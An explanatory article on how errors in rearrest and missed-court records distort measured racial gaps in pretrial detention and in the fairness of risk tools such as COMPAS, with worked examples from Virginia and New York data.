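# Measurement Error and Racial Disparities in Pretrial Detention and Risk Scores

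## Pretrial decisions, risk tools and the records used to judge them

Pretrial detention means holding a person in jail between arrest and the end of the criminal case, before any conviction. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a study of New York City by Picard, Watkins and colleagues, cites federal figures showing that about two in three people in local jails in 2016 were awaiting trial. Judges decide whom to detain, and in Virginia and New York City they detain a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Researchers have tried to work out how much of that gap comes from unequal treatment.

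Estimates of racial disparities in pretrial detention depend on how many people in each group would fail if released, which nobody observes directly. Pretrial failure means that a released defendant commits a new offence or misses a court date before the case ends. Recorded failure, usually a new arrest (rearrest) or a court record that the defendant missed a required hearing (failure to appear, or FTA), can differ from true failure, which is what actually happened. Many courts also use a risk tool, a scoring rule that estimates a defendant's chance of pretrial failure, and some researchers treat its recommendation to release or detain as further evidence. All of these records contain errors. If error rates differ between Black and white defendants, an estimated racial gap can come out too small, too large or with the wrong sign.

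### From arrest to recorded outcome

Suppose police in Norfolk, Virginia, arrest a man on a felony drug charge in early 2025. His case is convenient to follow because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) links records from eight data systems and tracks each defendant until the case closes or 15 months pass.

A police officer can release a person with a summons, an order to come to court. Police did this for 177,473 of the 300,961 adults in the Commission's 2023 data. The Commission leaves these adults out of its detention figures because police released them without a judge's decision. Police discretion has therefore already shaped the population used to measure racial gaps in detention.

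Our man instead goes before a magistrate, who sets the first terms of bail. The magistrate can release him on his own promise to return to court or on an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. The magistrate can also refuse bail or require a secured bond, which takes cash, property or a bail bondsman. If the man stays in jail, a pretrial services officer interviews him, looks into his background and writes a report with a recommendation for the court. State law sets out these duties, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) lists them. The officer also scores him on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), whose factors include the current charge, criminal history, employment and drug use (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023, *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification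 models*). The score places him at one of six risk levels, and a separate decision guide helps the officer use that level to recommend release or detention.

A judge then decides, and need not follow the advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, reports that in the first field experiment on a pretrial tool, judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. Most defendants are released at some point. In 2023, 79% of Virginia defendants whose most serious charge was a felony drug charge were released. If a released defendant misses a hearing, the court may file a charge for it. If police arrest him again, the arrest is reported to the State Police. The Commission counts him as having failed to appear if the court files contain such a charge, and as rearrested if he has a new in-state arrest for an offence that can carry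 jail time. Of the defendants released in the 2023 group, 13.9% were counted as having failed to appear and 18.6% as rearrested.

| Event | Who makes the record | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| First bail terms | Magistrate | e-Magistrate system |
| Days in jail | Local jail | Local Inmate Data System |
| Risk score and advice | Pretrial services officer | Department of Criminal Justice Services' case system |
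| Missed hearing, case result | Court | Court case management systems |
| New arrest | Police | State Police criminal records exchange |

These systems don't share an identification number for each person, so the Commission's staff match names and birthdates with a similarity algorithm, which tolerates typing errors but makes some mistakes.

Virginia's Pretrial Services Act describes pretrial agencies as helping judicial officers determine "the risk to public safety and the assurance of appearance". In 2019, by contrast, New York law kept judges from explicitly considering public safety, as Picard and colleagues note, which left the risk of a missed court date as the main legitimate concern. A study that grades New York judges by rearrest therefore uses a risk they were supposed to ignore. A judge who detained someone likely to skip court would look mistaken if that person had no later arrest.

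### How common the tools are

The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services counted 42,270 pretrial investigations in fiscal year 2025, by 35 agencies that serve 124 of the state's 133 cities and counties. Three of those agencies have switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a national tool that uses nine factors and needs no interview, and the state plans to move the rest to it by the end of 2028. The PSA gives separate scores for the risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, plus a flag for the risk of a violent arrest. In Virginia's version, neither the tool nor its companion guide to release conditions recommends release or detention, so research methods that rely on "detain" recommendations can't be applied to cases assessed after a county switches.

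Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which roughly half of US jurisdictions reported using a pretrial tool, and a 2020 estimate that two thirds of the population lived in a place that used one. A survey of 43 states by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance found that local jurisdictions chose the pretrial tool in 54% of cases and the state chose it in 27%, so scores from different counties often come from different instruments.

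### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

The raw detention gap is the difference between the shares of Black and white defendants whom judges detain. In Virginia in 2023, 14.7% of Black defendants and 11.5% of white defendants stayed in jail for the whole pretrial period, a gap of about three percentage points. Picard and colleagues found shares of 31% and 22% in New York City in 2015, a gap of nine points. The two gaps measure different things because the New York figures count everyone jailed as a result of the bail decision at the first hearing, including those who got out later. A man who raised his bond money after four days would count as detained in New York and as released in Virginia.

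Even the raw racial gap in pretrial detention reflects several decisions. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project* (2021) followed 11,487 people charged in October 2017 and found that 1,984 spent the entire pretrial period in jail. Magistrates had initially held 1,696 of them without bond, but another 226 had a secured bond and were not released. Setting a bond is a different decision from ordering detention, but a count of people in jail includes both groups.

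A second quantity, the equal-risk gap, is the difference in detention rates between Black and white defendants who pose the same true risk. This is the one that bears on unequal treatment. Researchers cannot observe one person's probability of failing if released, so they usually compare defendants with the same true outcome, looking separately at those who would fail and those who would not.

Either the raw gap or the equal-risk gap can be zero when the other is not. Suppose 40 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants in a court would fail. The judge detains half of the people who would fail and a fifth of those who would not, whatever their race. That puts 32 of every 100 Black defendants in jail (20 plus 12) and 26 of every 100 white defendants (10 plus 16), so the raw gap is six points and the equal-risk gap is zero. If the judge then detains 60% of white defendants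 who would fail and 25% of those who would not, but treats Black defendants as before, white detention rises to 32 of every 100. The raw gap disappears, although the judge now treats white defendants more harshly at both levels of risk.

Researchers often try to approximate the equal-risk gap by comparing people with similar charges. In Virginia's 2021–2023 data, half of the Black defendants and 43% of the white defendants faced a felony as their most serious charge. Among people charged with felonies, 77.9% of Black and 80.4% of white defendants were released before their case ended, compared with 95.3% and 96.0% among those charged with misdemeanours. The gap within each type of charge is smaller than the overall gap. However, charge type is a crude proxy for risk, and the charge is itself a record made by someone in the system.

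The recorded-failure gap is the difference between groups in the rate at which the files show a failure. In the New York data, 43% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants had a rearrest within two years, a gap of 17 points. This gap reflects the behavior of defendants and police, not judges' decisions, and it can mislead researchers who use it to adjust for risk. Picard and colleagues looked only at people with no rearrest and found that judges had detained 21% of the Black defendants and 17% of the white ones (15% in their chart). This restriction shrinks the detention gap from nine points to four, or to six using the chart's figure. The smaller gap is an estimate of the equal-risk gap only if "no rearrest" means "no failure". Their two-year window also runs well past the end of most cases, and only 36% of the defendants with a rearrest were rearrested while the original case was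 open.

### The error measures on one table

Statisticians describe a risk tool's mistakes with a few ratios. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, all released, a tool flags some as high risk.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of people who failed whom the tool flagged: 280 of 400, or 70%.
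- The false negative rate is the rest of that column, the people who failed without a flag: 120 of 400, or 30%.
- Specificity is the share of people who did not fail whom the tool left alone: 480 of 600, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who did not fail whom the tool flagged anyway: 120 of 600, or 20%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who went on to fail: 280 of 400, or 70%.

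The first four ratios are calculated by grouping people according to what they did and counting how the tool had labelled them, while PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who did what the tool predicted. Much of the argument about racial bias in risk tools stems from this difference.

Calibration applies the idea behind PPV to every level of a score. A tool is calibrated across racial groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of race. Picard and colleagues built a research tool for New York with five risk categories. It was close to perfectly calibrated in the top category, where the rearrest rate was between 70% and 72% for Black, Hispanic and white defendants. It was much less well calibrated in the middle category, where the rate was 39% for Black defendants, 33% for Hispanic defendants and 26% for white defendants.

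The same table can describe a judge's decisions, with "detained" in place of "flagged", but detained people have no chance to fail, so their outcomes are missing. It can also describe a record such as rearrest, whose sensitivity is the share of people with a true new offence who were arrested for it.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, using data from Broward County, Florida. They found that the tool had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that 23% of white defendants who were not rearrested had been labeled high-risk. The label was about twice as common among Black defendants who were not rearrested. Among white defendants who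 were rearrested, 48% had not been labeled high-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), answered that COMPAS had equal predictive value, so a high-risk label meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Northpointe also argued that the tool ranked people equally well in both groups. Other critics of ProPublica cited calibration and argued that unequal error rates were not evidence of racial bias.

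Neither side had its arithmetic wrong. Several groups of researchers soon proved that the two kinds of equality conflict, and the core of the proof fits in a few lines. Let *p* be the share of a group with the recorded outcome. The tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives

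false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. The only useful exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. For example, *p* is 40% for the 1,000 people in the table. If *p* is 20% in a second group, and both groups have a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30%, the false positive rate is 20% in the first group and 7.5% in the second. If both groups instead have a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, PPV in the second group falls to about 47%.

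Real tools are far from perfect predictors. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

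The Florida pattern also appears in New York. When Picard and colleagues flagged the top two categories of their New York tool, the false positive rate was 23% for Black defendants, 17% for Hispanic defendants and 10% for white defendants. Based on their rounded figures, about 64% of flagged Black defendants and 60% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, so the PPVs were fairly close. The tool's AUC was also nearly the same for the two groups (0.719 and 0.724). Flagging only the top category cut the false positive rates to 10% for Black defendants and 3% for white defendants. Far fewer people of either race would have faced detention by mistake, but the ratio between the two groups' rates increased.

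Which measure should count depends partly on who is asking. A judge deciding what to do with a flagged defendant wants to know how likely that person is to fail, which PPV or calibration can show. A defendant who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that such a person is labelled high-risk. Published evaluations tend to address the judge's question. The review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found broadly similar predictive validity across racial groups in 11 studies, with lower validity for defendants of colour in three of them, but it relied on predictive parity, and comparing error rates might have given a different result.

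Despite their disagreements, ProPublica and Northpointe both treated rearrest as the true outcome, though some offences never lead to an arrest and some arrests follow no offence. The *p* in the formula is therefore a rearrest rate, and the two kinds of equality conflict because rearrest rates differ between groups. The cells of the table also depend on rearrest. If a white defendant committed a new offence but police never caught him, the data count him as a false positive if COMPAS flagged him, although the tool was right. If COMPAS did not flag him, the data count a correct "low risk" label, although the tool missed him. Fogliato and colleagues later reanalysed the Florida data assuming that there were many such defendants.

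## How errors in outcome records change a measured racial gap

If police failed to record some offences by white defendants in Florida, as Fogliato and colleagues supposed, then the measured white rearrest rate, the gap between it and the Black rate, and the tool's apparent error rates are all wrong. The size and direction of each distortion depend on the sensitivity and specificity of the records in each group. A few hypothetical courts are enough to show how.

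### The recorded rate in one group

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 released defendants fail. The files have a sensitivity of 0.60, so 240 of the 400 have a failure on record and 160 do not. The files have a specificity of 0.95, so 30 of the 600 people who did not fail have a failure on record anyway, perhaps because police arrested the wrong person or a clerk entered a missed hearing under the wrong name. That makes 270 recorded failures, a rate of 27% instead of 40%. For any group,

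recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2023) uses a statistical model based on the same formula, in which sensitivity and specificity can vary from person to person.

A recorded rate can be right even when many individual records are wrong. With the same error rates and a true rate of 11%, about as many failures would be missed as falsely recorded, so the recorded rate would also be 11%.

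### Equal error rates in both groups

The formula can be rearranged as

recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate.

If both groups have the same error rates, the first term is the same for both and drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

recorded gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap.

With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor is 0.55, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to 5.5.

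| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| True failures on record | 24% | 18% | 6 |
| False records | 3% | 3.5% | −0.5 |
| Recorded failure rate | 27% | 21.5% | 5.5 |

Missed failures account for 4 of the 4.5 lost points. False records account for the other half point, because more white defendants did not fail, so more of them could have a false record of failure.

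The errors change the ratio between the groups less than they change the gap in percentage points. The true Black rate is 1.33 times the white rate, and the recorded Black rate is 1.26 times the recorded white rate. Without false records, the ratio would stay at 1.33 (24% against 18%), but the gap would still shrink to six points. Two researchers with the same files could therefore disagree about how much the errors matter because one reports the ratio and the other the difference.

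The factor is positive as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, which means that people who failed are more likely to have a recorded failure than people who did not. Hochstedler Webb and Wells rely on this assumption in their correction method, and it seems safe for arrests. So if error rates are equal, the recorded gap has the right sign on average, and it averages zero when the true gap is zero. The estimate from any one dataset can still be too large by chance, as van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) point out in *Reflection on modern methods*.

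Some researchers learn that random noise in an outcome does no harm, but this rule applies to outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as body weight, and not to yes/no outcomes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proves that a linear regression recovers the right coefficients if the error is unrelated to both the predictors and the true outcome. A yes/no outcome can't meet that condition. Someone who failed can only be misrecorded as not failing, and someone who did not fail can only be misrecorded as failing, so the error always depends on the truth. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) calls the rule a common misconception and lists the use of arrests in place of crimes as an example of a misclassified outcome.

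### Error rates that differ by race

Suppose that 30% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants fail. The files contain no false records, but they capture only 60% of failures by Black defendants and 45% of failures by white defendants (sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.45). The recorded failure rates are then 18% and 13.5%, a gap of 4.5 points even though the true rates are equal. The same files can also hide or reverse a real gap.

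| True rate, Black | True rate, white | True gap (points) | Recorded rate, Black | Recorded rate, white | Recorded gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 18% | 13.5% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 35% | −5 | 18% | 15.75% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 40% | −10 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | 24% | 13.5% | 10.5 |

When there are no false records, the recorded gap has two parts:

recorded gap = white sensitivity × true gap + Black true rate × (Black sensitivity − white sensitivity).

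In the last row of the table, missed failures shrink the real gap by more than half, to 4.5 points, and the difference in sensitivity adds 6 points. The measured gap of 10.5 points is close to the real one only because these two errors nearly cancel.

The New York City rearrest rates were 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. If both groups truly reoffended at the same rate and there were no false arrests, this gap would arise only if the records' sensitivity for white reoffenders were about 60% of their sensitivity for Black reoffenders (26 divided by 43). A smaller difference in sensitivity would explain only part of the gap.

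Differential error can arise even when everyone is treated the same for the same conduct. Suppose that court files record 80% of missed hearings and police files record 30% of new offences, whatever the defendant's race. If missed hearings make up 60% of Black defendants' failures and 30% of white defendants' failures, the overall sensitivities are 0.60 and 0.45, the same figures as in the table. An analyst who combines the two kinds of failure would then find a gap in sensitivity that comes from the mix of failures.

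False records can matter more than one would expect from how few there are. If the true rates are again 30% and sensitivity is 0.60 in both groups, but specificity is 0.95 for Black defendants and 0.98 for white defendants, the recorded rates are 21.5% and 19.4%, a gap of 2.1 points. A difference of three percentage points in sensitivity would have produced a gap of only 0.9 points, because sensitivity affects only the 30% of defendants who fail, while false records can occur among the other 70%.

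### A tool that treats both groups alike can look biased

Record errors also change the measured fairness of a risk tool. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants are released, and 300 in each group reoffend. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others, regardless of race. The records for Black defendants are complete, but a random third of the white reoffenders have no arrest on record.

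| | Black defendants, and white defendants in truth | White defendants on record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 120 | 80 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 560 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 25% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 37.5% |

The tool flagged 60 of the 100 hidden reoffenders, and those correct flags are recorded as mistakes. An auditor using these records would conclude that the tool is too harsh on white defendants, because more of them appear to be wrongly flagged and a smaller share of those flagged are rearrested. If the developer responded by making white defendants harder to flag, the tool would begin to treat the two groups differently.

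Fogliato and colleagues prove more generally that when there are no false arrests and hidden reoffenders are a random subset of all reoffenders, the false negative rate stays the same and the recorded PPV equals the true PPV multiplied by the share of reoffenders on record (here 56% × two thirds). The recorded AUC also moves toward 0.5, but only from 0.70 to 0.675 in this example. If the hidden reoffenders are not a random subset, any of these measures can move differently, and Fogliato and colleagues can give only a range for each.

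They also built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated the rearrest risk of white offenders. This matches the pattern in the table, but we would also see it if the score really were too harsh on white offenders, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the arrest data.

In Florida, by contrast, the recorded false positive rate was higher among Black defendants. If only white reoffenders were missing from the records, and at random, the true false positive rate for white defendants would be lower than the recorded one, and the racial gap would be wider than ProPublica reported. The same error would make the recorded PPV for white defendants too low. The predictive values that Northpointe cited as equal in defence of COMPAS would then actually differ, and flagged Black defendants would be less likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants.

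Fairness constraints are rules that force a tool's predictions to meet some standard of equal treatment. Critics say that they make predictions less accurate and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reply that the critics measure accuracy against rearrest, and that a drop in accuracy against a biased record is a poor measure of harm to society. They are right, but most fairness constraints use the same records. In the example above, the tool's true error rates were already equal, and a constraint that equalised the recorded false positive rates would have made them unequal. A constraint can make predictions of actual offending more accurate if it shifts them in the opposite direction from the error in the records, but arrest data alone don't show which direction that is.

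### Controlling for a noisy record

Researchers often estimate the racial gap in detention at equal risk by comparing Black and white defendants with the same recorded outcome. This comparison can produce a racial gap even when the errors in the record are the same for both groups.

Suppose a judge detains 80% of the people who would fail if released and 20% of those who would not, regardless of race. The true failure rates are 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants. The records include half of the failures in each group and no false ones. Suppose also that the records cover what detained people would have done if released, which sets aside the separate problem of missing outcomes.

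| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 400 | 200 |
| Detained | 440 | 320 |
| No recorded failure | 800 | 900 |
| No recorded failure, but would fail | 200 | 100 |
| No recorded failure, and detained | 280 | 240 |
| Detention rate among people with no recorded failure | 35% | 27% |

Among people with no recorded failure, a quarter of the Black defendants and a ninth of the white defendants would in fact fail. The judge detains most of those who would fail, so the detention rate in this group is eight percentage points higher for Black defendants, although race played no part in any decision. Among people with a recorded failure, the detention rate is 80% for both Black and white defendants.

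The raw gap in detention is 12 points (44% against 32%). A linear regression of detention on race and recorded failure, with equal numbers in each group, would reduce the gap to 7.2 points. With a perfect record of failure, the same regression would reduce it to zero. A researcher might well read the remaining 7.2 points as discrimination, but they remain because errors in the record let the regression adjust for only part of the difference in risk.

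The four-point detention gap that Picard and colleagues found among New York defendants with no rearrest could arise in this way without any unequal treatment. It could also understate unequal treatment. In the court where 30% of each group would fail and the records include 60% of Black failures and 45% of white failures, the race-blind judge would detain 28.8% of the Black defendants with no recorded failure and 31.4% of the white ones. The judge looks harsher toward white defendants because more of their failures are hidden, so a judge who was somewhat harsher toward Black defendants could look even-handed.

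The same problem arises in other fields. Economists have used test scores to control for skill when comparing the wages of Black and white workers. Bollinger (2003), in *Measurement Error in Human Capital and the Black-White Wage Gap*, warns that a noisy score can bias the estimated effect of race even if race is measured correctly. In education research, Rothstein and Wozny (2012) argue that poor measures of family income led earlier studies to greatly overstate the test score gap between Black and white children with the same family income. More generally, van Smeden and colleagues note that random error in a control variable can bias an estimate in either direction.

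### What changes in a logistic regression

Researchers often study yes/no outcomes with logistic regression, which uses the odds of an event, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If race is the only predictor, its coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, one group's odds divided by the other's. In the court with true rates of 40% and 30%, the true odds ratio is 1.56. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the recorded odds ratio is 1.35. The coefficient falls from 0.44 to 0.30, or by 32%, while the gap in percentage points falls by 45%. The factor of 0.55 therefore doesn't apply to logistic coefficients.

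In a hypothetical trial in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients respond, which gives a rate ratio of 2, a difference of 0.4 and an odds ratio of 6. If 60% of the responses in each group were recorded and no false ones were, the rate ratio would still be 2, but the difference would fall to 0.24 and the odds ratio to about 2.9.

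When an event is uncommon, false records of it can bias an odds ratio more than missed events do. In simulations for *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the estimated odds ratio was only 1% to 3% too high when sensitivity was imperfect but equal in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and specificity was perfect. With a specificity of 0.99, it was 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. Pretrial failure is common enough that missed failures matter too.

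Errors also change the shape of the relationship between risk and recorded failure. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 as risk rises. But with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, the chance of a recorded failure stays between 5% and 60%, even for people who are certain not to fail or certain to fail. The model therefore fits the wrong curve, and Meyer and Mittag show that the coefficients need not all shrink by the same proportion, even if the errors are unrelated to every predictor. They studied probit, a similar model, and found that this extra distortion was small in their simulations.

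Meyer and Mittag's main evidence comes from food stamps, a US welfare benefit. They matched low-income households' answers to two surveys in Illinois and Maryland with administrative records of who received the benefit. In one survey 26% of true recipients did not report it, and in the other 39% did not. They first added errors to the administrative records at random, at the same rates as in the surveys. The coefficients in a linear model shrank by about 28% and 42%, as the simple formula predicts, and those in a probit model shrank by about 21% and 32%.

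The results were different for the real survey answers, because households' mistakes were related to their income and age. In the survey with more errors, the linear coefficient for households headed by someone aged 50 or older was 22% too small. Scaling it up on the assumption that the errors were random would have made it about 35% too large. In every case that Meyer and Mittag examined, methods that wrongly assumed random errors gave worse results than ignoring the errors.

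In a study of racial gaps, the main worry is outcome errors that are related to race, the predictor of interest. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2025), in *COMBO and COMMA*, warn that errors related to a predictor can exaggerate a coefficient or flip its sign. Their 2023 paper finds that many earlier corrections assume the same error rates for everyone or need a sample of cases whose true outcome is known. Statisticians have given errors in outcomes less attention than errors in predictors, according to *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016).

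### Why a larger sample does not help

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not remove bias caused by errors in the records. In the court where 30% of each group fail, the true gap is zero but the recorded gap is 4.5 points. With 250 defendants in each group, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 11 points, and most studies of that size would correctly fail to find a gap. With 2,500 in each group the interval would run from 2.5 to 6.5 points, and with 25,000 from about 3.9 to 5.1, so the larger studies would wrongly exclude zero.

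Adjusting for a noisy control has the same problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated studies that test whether one variable matters after controlling for another that is measured imperfectly. False positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measurements, and in some cases their rate approached 100%.

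Even an unlimited number of cases would yield only two numbers, a recorded rate of 18% for Black defendants and 13.5% for white defendants. These rates depend on six unknowns: the true rate, sensitivity and specificity for each group. If specificity is perfect in both groups, the recorded rates are consistent with true rates of 30% in both groups and sensitivities of 0.60 for Black defendants and 0.45 for white defendants. They are also consistent with true rates of 40% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants and a sensitivity of 0.45 in both groups.

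Predictors other than race can sometimes narrow the range of true racial gaps that fit the same records. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) shows when a logistic regression on faulty outcomes has only one solution. The predictors that affect the true outcome must take at least four different values between them, and race coded as Black or white takes two. Age or the number of prior arrests could supply the other values, but the result covers only records whose sensitivity and specificity are the same for everyone.

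## Rearrest as a record of new crime

The sensitivity of rearrest records, meaning the chance that an offence leads to an arrest, depends on what the person did, where it happened and whether anyone called the police, and all of these can differ between Black and white defendants. In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the large body of research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They point out that most tests of risk tools still treat arrest as an unbiased measure, and that few researchers have tried to estimate how much bias the arrest records add. Researchers know more about the records themselves, although the direction of the evidence varies by offence.

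### From an offence to an entry in the files

Suppose the Norfolk man punches an acquaintance after his release. For this to count as a rearrest, the police have to hear of it, find him and decide to arrest him. Someone then has to report the arrest to the State Police, and the Commission's staff have to match it to his earlier case.

Police never learn of most crimes, so those crimes cannot lead to a rearrest. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) presents results from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which federal interviewers ask a national sample of households about crimes against them, including those not reported to the police. Police learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, want to protect the offender or think the police won't help. Reporting can also differ by the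 victim's race. Police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims and 48% of those against white victims in 2024, compared with 56% and 42% in 2023. In about three in five violent incidents with a Black or white victim who could describe the offender's race, the offender was of the same race as the victim. More reporting by Black victims therefore brings more Black offenders to police attention.

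Drug possession, drug sales and traffic offences rarely have a victim who reports them. Police find them mostly by looking for them, so where officers patrol and whom they stop largely determine which of these offences are recorded.

Police do not make an arrest for every offence they know about. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, calculated how often violent incidents known to police in 16 states led to an arrest. Multiplying their rates by the survey's reporting rates gives a rough estimate of the chance that a violent offence leads to an arrest.

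| Offence | Police heard of it, 2023 | Police heard of it, 2024 | Known incidents that led to an arrest | Rough chance of arrest per offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 46% | 24% | 24% | 6–11% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 24% | 10–18% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 50% | 29–35% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The estimates in the last column are crude. The survey and the police data cover different years and places and define rape differently. Some of the change in reporting between 2023 and 2024 is also probably due to chance, because the 2024 figures come from only half of the usual sample. But the estimates are not far from national totals. The 2024 FBI figures reported by Fox News show about one arrest for every three violent offences, not counting offences that police never heard about.

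These are also chances per offence, while a pretrial study counts people. If each offence has a 20% chance of leading to an arrest, someone who commits three has a 49% chance of being rearrested at least once. So if reoffenders in one group commit more offences each, the records will capture a larger share of that group's reoffenders, even if police treat everyone alike. The most active offenders may be an exception. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and face a low chance of arrest for each.

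The remaining errors come from record-keeping. Virginia counts only in-state arrests, so a Norfolk man arrested in North Carolina appears not to have been rearrested. Name matching can also fail, most often for people with very common names or names that clerks spell in several ways, and the rate of these errors could differ by race.

### Arrests without a new offence

Police need only probable cause to make an arrest, a much lower standard than conviction requires. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for the most serious offences, but they could not identify wrongful arrests in police data. They also cite research showing that street stops and other forms of over-policing are more common in mostly Black areas. If more stops of innocent people lead to more mistaken arrests, specificity is lower for Black defendants and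 their recorded failure rate is too high.

A person may also be arrested after release for a crime committed before it. Suppose a court releases a man in March, and in April police arrest him for a burglary he committed in January. A study that goes by the date of arrest will wrongly count the burglary as a new offence.

Researchers could count only arrests that end in a conviction, which would remove some of these errors. However, prosecutors also drop charges against guilty people, for example when a victim stops cooperating, so the stricter rule raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. It also adds a source of bias, because someone in jail on a new charge has a strong reason to plead guilty and go home, even if the evidence is weak. A racial gap in detention can therefore produce a racial gap in convictions.

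### Drug offences and self-reports

For drug offences, arrest records probably exaggerate the Black share of offending. Fogliato and colleagues describe ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. National surveys have generally found that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at a considerably higher rate. This suggests that a Black user is more likely than a white user to have an arrest record.

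Police may care more about drug selling than drug use, and surveys of use provide little information about who sells. Differences in how people sell could also explain part of the arrest gap, since officers can see a sale on a street corner more easily than one in an apartment. This would make the arrest gap weaker evidence of police prejudice, but it would not make arrests a better measure of offending, because someone who sells indoors commits the same offence and is less likely to have it recorded.

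Some surveys ask people about crimes they have committed. Sohoni, Ousey and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Gap in Self-Reported Offending by Race*, pooled such studies and found that nearly all the associations between race and self-reported crime were extremely weak. Taken at face value, this would mean that most of the racial gap in arrests does not come from differences in offending. But self-report data come mainly from young people in particular places, and people may hide or forget what they did. The results are a poor guide to serious violence among adults, for which victims' reports are better.

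### Violent offenders as victims describe them

Victims can describe offenders whom police never caught. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compares victims' descriptions in the national survey with FBI arrest data, and appears to be the latest official report to do so. It excludes murder because murder victims can't be surveyed. The percentages below are shares of all offenders or arrestees, and Hispanic people are counted as a separate group.

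| | Offenders, all incidents | Offenders, incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfatal violent crime, Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Nonfatal violent crime, white | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Without simple assault, Black | 35.9% | 42.8% | 36.1% |
| Without simple assault, white | 43.8% | 40.9% | 38.7% |

For violent crime excluding simple assault, Beck concludes that police arrested Black and white people in proportion to their involvement. There was no statistically significant difference between either group's share of offenders and its share of arrestees. For all nonfatal violent crime, including simple assault, white people made up 52% of offenders but only 46% of arrests, a statistically significant difference.

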